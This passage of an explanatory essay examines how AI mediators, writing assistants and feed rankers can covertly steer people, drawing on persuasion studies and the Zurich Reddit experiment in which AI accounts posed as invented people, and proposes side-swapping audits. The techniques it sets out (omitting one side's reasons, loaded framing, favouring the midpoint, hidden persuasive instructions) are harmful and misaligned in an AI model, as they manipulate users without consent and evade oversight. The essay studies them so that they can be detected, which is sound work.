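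The project's announcement also describes the effects of a ranking change as "permanent, and potentially compounding". The study collected data for six months, but participants had used the altered feeds for only three to four months by the final survey, which just 3,739 people answered. Nobody measured what happened after the extension stopped working. A platform can, however, keep a ranking running indefinitely, which is an advantage over one-off exercises that reduce the warmth gap by an average of 5.4 degrees but whose effect tends to fade.

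Platforms may also refuse to re-rank their feeds. Jason Burton and his colleagues, who tested alternative rankings in a separate experiment, suggest in the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* that regulation may be necessary if such rankings threaten the companies' business model. Yet companies do sometimes change their rankings voluntarily. Bier said that X had made its reply predictor favour friends' posts by a factor of 15, and that ragebait fell about tenfold.

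Some of the Challenge's researchers are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let people on Bluesky and related networks choose or design a prosocial feed. The volunteers who pick these feeds may already be less hostile than other users. To learn whether the ranking changes anyone, the project would still need to randomly assign some of the volunteers a different feed.

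## How a helper could steer people towards a conclusion

Tools that rewrite messages, mediate, draft group statements or re-rank feeds choose words or posts for people, so any of them could push people towards one side of a dispute without arguing for it. A chatbot that flatters one user agrees with them, but a helper that serves both people can favour one side in less obvious ways. If the model helping Ruth and Colin leaned slightly towards the cycle lane, it could favour Ruth in at least five such ways.

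| Way of steering | What it might look like on Station Road |
|---|---|
| Leaving out a reason | A summary mentions Colin's lost trade but not his customers who can't walk far |
| Softening one side more than the other | Ruth's attack becomes gentler, while Colin's claim becomes weaker |
| Choosing the terms | The mediator calls the plan "the safety scheme", not "the loss of 14 parking spaces" |
| Treating the midpoint as reasonable | It recommends keeping seven of the 14 spaces |
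| Proposing the settlement | It opens with "Where should the disabled bays go?", which takes the lane for granted |

Suppose the mediator posts, "Ruth wants a kerb because a van hit her daughter. Colin is worried about losing trade." Both sentences are true, and each person gets one. But the summary includes Ruth's strongest reason and leaves out Colin's, which is that some of his customers can't walk far. A neighbour who reads only this summary will weigh an injured child against a shopkeeper's takings, and will probably side with Ruth. The choice would be harder if the summary mentioned those customers.

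Softening can help or hurt a writer, depending on what the model softens.

| Draft | Rewording | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth: "So your parking matters more than a child's life." | "I'm worried that parking is coming before children's safety." | She sounds kinder and gives nothing up |
| Colin: "Take out the parking and the shops are finished." | "Taking out the parking might be hard on some of the shops." | He sounds kinder but claims much less |

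Both rewordings are politer than the drafts, so a test of tone would find that the assistant had treated the two writers equally well.

Splitting the difference rewards whoever makes the more extreme demand, even though it sounds neutral. Colin wants to keep all 14 spaces and Ruth wants to remove them all, so the midpoint is seven. If Colin had also demanded six new spaces, the midpoint would have been ten. Seven spaces might not suit either of them, since they could leave half the road without a kerb and still not include a disabled bay.

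### Convergence and drift

Steering can be visible in how people's opinions change. Suppose Ruth and Colin rate their support for the lane from 0 to 100 before and after a mediated discussion.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colin | 20 | 24 | +4 |
| Ruth | 80 | 79 | −1 |
| Gap between them | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Midpoint | 50 | 51.5 | +1.5 |

*Convergence* means that two sides' opinions move closer together, and *drift* means that their midpoint moves towards one side. Here the gap shrank by 5 points, but the midpoint drifted 1.5 points towards the lane because Colin moved 4 points and the other person moved 1. A study that reported only the gap would not show this drift.

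Drift doesn't prove that the helper steered anyone. Colin may have learned something true that happens to favour the lane, or the drift might have happened without the helper. That second possibility makes the shifts in the Habermas Machine's citizens' assembly hard to interpret without a control group. A helper can also steer people without causing drift. If a mediator talked Colin up to 30 and Ruth down to 70, it would have steered both of them, but the midpoint would stay at 50.

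Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, built a chatbot to steer people towards a conclusion deliberately. In his first experiment, 811 Americans rated how much the next administration should support Ukraine, from 1 (stop all support) to 7 (do whatever it takes to help Ukraine win). They then had up to six minutes to talk to a chatbot built on GPT-4o, which had hidden instructions to persuade them to choose 4, "keep the current level of support". Polarization fell by about 20 percentage points compared with a control group, and an effect was still detectable a month later.

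The control chatbot may have exaggerated the difference, because Walter told it to make people feel validated and leave more confident in their original opinion, even though he calls it neutral. People who talked to the persuasive chatbot also said they better understood those with different opinions, although most measures of their feelings towards those people hardly changed. Walter didn't test whether that understanding was accurate.

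He treats 4 as the "unpolarized" answer, but 4 was also existing policy, so the chatbot was in effect arguing for the status quo. Colin's position on Station Road is also the status quo, so a mediator that treated leaving things alone as the moderate choice would favour him, even if it spoke politely to Ruth.

### How much a model can change minds

Models can be very persuasive when somebody instructs them to be. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change others' opinions on British political issues. The models beat elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to a model, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders.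 In a separate test, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised 6.6p more per person than a nonpolitical chat did, and the AI raised 21.3p more.

The advantage seems to come from how much information models can supply. They averaged 294 words per reply, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation, down from 37, and did no better than debaters who had trained against the AI. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

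This is a good reason for a mediator to keep messages short. It is also a reason not to rely on how well understood people feel when judging a mediator. Participants rated the unrestricted model 6.8 points higher than the restricted one for making them feel understood, but it also changed their opinions more. A company that chose between mediators by asking "Did you feel understood?" might pick the more persuasive one without meaning to.

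When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

A model's instructions may matter more than its usual political lean. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found that telling a model to argue for one side moved voters by more than 10 percentage points compared with letting it talk naturally. Without such instructions, they detected no persuasion and could rule out any effect large enough to matter by a threshold they had set in advance. This is reassuring if the mediator's owner doesn't care about Station Road, but less so if the council pays for the mediator and wants its cycle lane.

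### Covert persuasion in everyday use

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden instructions during everyday chatbot use rather than in a one-off survey. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose chatbot for tasks such as planning trips and checking facts. After four weeks, some of the chatbots began arguing against the user's opinion on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Other voters used an ordinary version of the chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject.

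| Treatment | Change in attitudes (standard deviations) | Change in support for paying $1,500 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The 1-point change could easily be due to chance. The comparison also slightly favours the open conversation, because the researchers measured its effect immediately afterwards, while many people had last seen a covert argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who'd had an opening for a covert argument within the previous day, the covert effect was about 0.10 standard deviations, less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

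Covert persuasion had so little effect partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the home page. This limit wouldn't apply to a mediator in the Station Road thread, where every message is about the lane.

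A smaller test in the same study more closely resembles mediation. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to be either positive about it or balanced. The positive version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as the eight weeks of covert argument did, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. So a hidden slant has more effect when people are already discussing the subject.

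Users were slightly more likely to call the covertly persuasive chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. So a company that steered its customers would risk losing them. But a mediator that only leaves out reasons would probably be harder to catch than a chatbot that keeps bringing up basic income.

### Assistants that change the writer's mind

A rewriting assistant could also change Ruth's own opinion. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. The assistant influenced both what people wrote and the opinions they reported in a survey afterwards.

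*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two more experiments, with 2,582 people. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant writing about the death penalty types "In my view", and the assistant finishes the sentence with an argument for making it illegal. On a five-point scale, people who saw biased suggestions moved almost half a point towards the assistant's position, including those who accepted none of the suggestions. About three quarters of the people with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Ruth's opinion might change even if she rejected every suggestion, because she would have to read them first.

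The researchers biased these assistants on purpose. The assistant in the gun-policy chats, which was meant to change only the tone, had no such effect, so suggestions about what to say are probably riskier than suggestions about how to say it.

Careful users can still miss an omission. The participants in *Reactive Writers* (2026) accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. If Ruth's assistant offers three points about children's safety and none about access for disabled people, she may sincerely agree with all three. The researchers warn that their study can't firmly establish cause and effect, and that they designed their assistant to be opinionated.

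Summaries can influence readers in a similar way. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search results, some of which included an AI summary. Those who saw one ended up with attitudes closer to the summary's position, and the effect was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle. A mediator's summary pinned to the top of the Station Road thread might have a similar effect on neighbours who never read the comments.

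An assistant can also make its user more persuasive. In later experiments by Röttger and colleagues, readers trusted the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs with about 1.6p more out of 20p. The AI paragraphs also changed readers' opinions by 1.4 points more out of 100 than the writers' own paragraphs did. This difference was 2.9 points when the AI had greatly changed how the writer came across, but there was no clear difference when it had changed little. Some of the persuasive advantage may be deserved, because the AI versions were clearer and more informative. Still, if Ruth were the only one with an assistant, the neighbours might find her case more convincing even though her reasons were no better.

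### When warnings help

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk to ChatGPT about a belief that most economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. The strongest of the warnings shown beforehand said that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party's sources, and showed the head of OpenAI with one of that party's politicians. Participants' belief fell by 0.86 points on a scale from 0 to 4 with this warning and by 1.20 without it, so the warning made ChatGPT 28% less persuasive.

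People who saw the warning wrote more and argued back more. Warnings did nothing for the people with biased writing assistants, whom the researchers had told to be careful both before and after they wrote. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. This may be because a suspicious person can argue back in a conversation, but may not see a few words that complete their own sentence as an argument. The warnings also differed, since only ChatGPT's users read that it was biased against their own party.

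A warning that makes people resist persuasion can make them resist facts too. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the share of people who completely gave up the misconception fell from 34% to 22% with the strongest warning. If Colin thought the mediator was against shopkeepers, he might not believe its correct statement that both lanes would stay open to traffic.

### Consent and the Zurich experiment

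On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI to write replies there. According to The Decoder, the experiment lasted four months and included 1,783 comments.

In *META* (2025), the forum's moderators, the CMV Mod Team, told users that some of the AI accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers had also used another model to guess people's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts, so that they could personalize the replies. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalized ones without consulting it again.

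The researchers apologized for breaking the forum's rule against undisclosed AI. They said they had checked every comment for harm, that telling people would have made the study unfeasible, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. The moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the information scientist Casey Fiesler, who called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

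404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* points out that the study had no controls for bots, trolls or deleted posts, so its results might not have shown much anyway.

The best argument for the researchers is that people on this forum ask others to challenge their views, but asking for counterarguments doesn't mean agreeing to hear invented testimony. If a man says he is a rape survivor, readers will treat his experience as evidence, and in this case the man was made up. The deception may also harm people who never saw the comments, because the forum depends on its members believing that they are talking to each other.

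The claim that secrecy was necessary is also weaker than it sounds. Velez and colleagues tested covert persuasion on people who knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material, but didn't know the topic. Knowing this may have made them more resistant to persuasion, but it also let them decline to take part.

Ruth and Colin haven't asked anyone to change their minds, so if they accept help from a mediator whose hidden goal is to win support for the lane, they haven't agreed to what it is doing. The same is true if its hidden goal is to bring them both to the middle, which many people would consider harmless. Secrecy may not even help move people to the middle. In Walter's second experiment, on immigration, people who read a plain list of arguments moved towards the centre about as much as people who talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal.

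### An audit that swaps the sides

Auditors could test a helper for all five kinds of steering, but no single test would be enough.

| Check | What auditors would do | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the sides | Run the helper on a mirror image of each argument | Softer edits or kinder terms for one side |
| Compare edits and omissions | List each person's claims and reasons, then see which survive | Missing reasons and weakened claims |
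| Measure drift | Compare opinions with and without the helper | Steering by any method, if it moves the midpoint |
| Disclose the goal | Publish the helper's instructions | A preferred settlement, or a push towards the middle |
| Let users reject its text | Record how often each side does so | Wording that one side doesn't accept |

An audit could swap the positions in the Station Road thread while keeping the roles and tone the same. Colin now writes, "Without the lane the shops are finished. Half my customers cycle and some of them can't drive." Ruth answers, "So your bike lane matters more than a child's life. A cyclist hit my daughter on that road in March." If the assistant weakens "finished" to "might struggle" only when Colin opposes the lane, it is favouring the lane. If it does so in both versions, it may be unfair to shopkeepers or may just hedge too much, but it isn't taking sides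 on the lane. Unlike Anthropic's paired-prompt test, this audit would check whether and how the assistant changed each claim.

Auditors should also vary whose comments the model reads first. Suppose they give a mediator 200 pairs of statements in both orders and count the reasons that its summaries keep, with these invented results:

| | Supporters' reasons kept | Opponents' reasons kept |
|---|---|---|
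| Supporter's statement first | 88% | 72% |
| Opponent's statement first | 84% | 76% |

On average, the summaries keep 86% of supporters' reasons and 74% of opponents', a gap of 12 percentage points. The order of the statements explains little of this gap, since the summaries keep 82% of the reasons in the first statement and 78% of those in the second, a difference of 4 points. The summaries may drop more of opponents' reasons because opponents gave more of them, or more unusual ones, which the mirrored threads would help to check.

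Velez and colleagues argue that outside auditors can catch covert persuasion because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. This is true of an added argument, but to notice that the chatbot left something out, auditors would also need the original comments.

To measure drift, researchers would randomly assign pairs of opponents to argue with or without the helper, then compare how far the midpoints moved. If midpoints typically vary by about 10 points for unrelated reasons, the researchers would need about 700 pairs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a drift of 1.5 points. That would be feasible for a large platform but not for a small newspaper.

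The audit also has to include the helper's instructions. Walter's chatbot pushed both sides towards the centre, so it could treat mirrored arguments identically and cause no drift. An auditor would have to read its instructions to learn its purpose. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) call for more openness about prompts and transcripts in research on chatbots that correct false beliefs, and the same openness would suit mediators.

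People need the right to reject a helper's text, but it gives them only weak protection, because people rarely edited AI paragraphs even when the AI had exaggerated their politics. It would protect Colin better if the helper showed him his original comment next to its summary and listed the reasons it had left out. He could then restore his point about customers who can't walk far without having to notice that it was missing.

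### Human mediators and factual corrections

Human mediators also steer people when they decide whom to ask first, which complaint to repeat and when to suggest a deal. In his second experiment, Walter offered people a dollar for moving an opponent towards the centre and told them not to reveal this goal. They did about as well as the chatbot. The experiment had no untreated group, so random changes in people's answers may explain some of the movement in every group, but the comparison between humans and AI is still fair.

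It would therefore be unreasonable to demand that a model have no influence. Auditors could compare its drift with the drift that human mediators cause in similar disputes. But a model's bias could do more harm than a person's. One human mediator may favour cyclists and another shopkeepers, whereas a popular model might lean the same way in every town that used it. A model is much easier to check, though, because auditors can give it the same argument a thousand times with the sides swapped, while a human mediator would remember the first version.

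Correcting a factual error isn't bias, even when it causes drift. Suppose Colin believes the council will close Station Road to cars, and the mediator shows him drawings in which both lanes stay open to cars. If his support for the lane rises from 20 to 24 and Ruth's stays at 80, the midpoint drifts by 2 points. A mediator that kept quiet to avoid this drift would leave Colin misinformed.

Chatbots can be good at correcting false beliefs. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. *Science* is reviewing the best-known of these studies because of problems with its data processing, but Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that a reanalysis gave similar results. Wardle and colleagues read the conversations from that study and found that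 the people most committed to a theory often resisted, and that some dismissed the chatbot as naive.

Even accurate corrections can steer people if the mediator corrects only one person. Suppose Ruth also claimed that Station Road had more accidents than any other road in the county, but the county's figures showed otherwise. A mediator that corrected Colin's mistake and ignored hers would be taking her side, even if everything it said was true. To detect this, auditors would need someone who hadn't seen the mediator's messages to list both people's errors.

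Some apparent errors are partly matters of judgment. One misconception DiGiuseppe and Robison used was that "Buy American" policies make the country richer. Most economists reject this, but a person could accept the correction and still support such policies to protect jobs in their town. Colin's claim that the shops are finished is a prediction. A mediator could fairly show him what happened to takings on similar streets, but marking his prediction as false would decide part of the argument for him.
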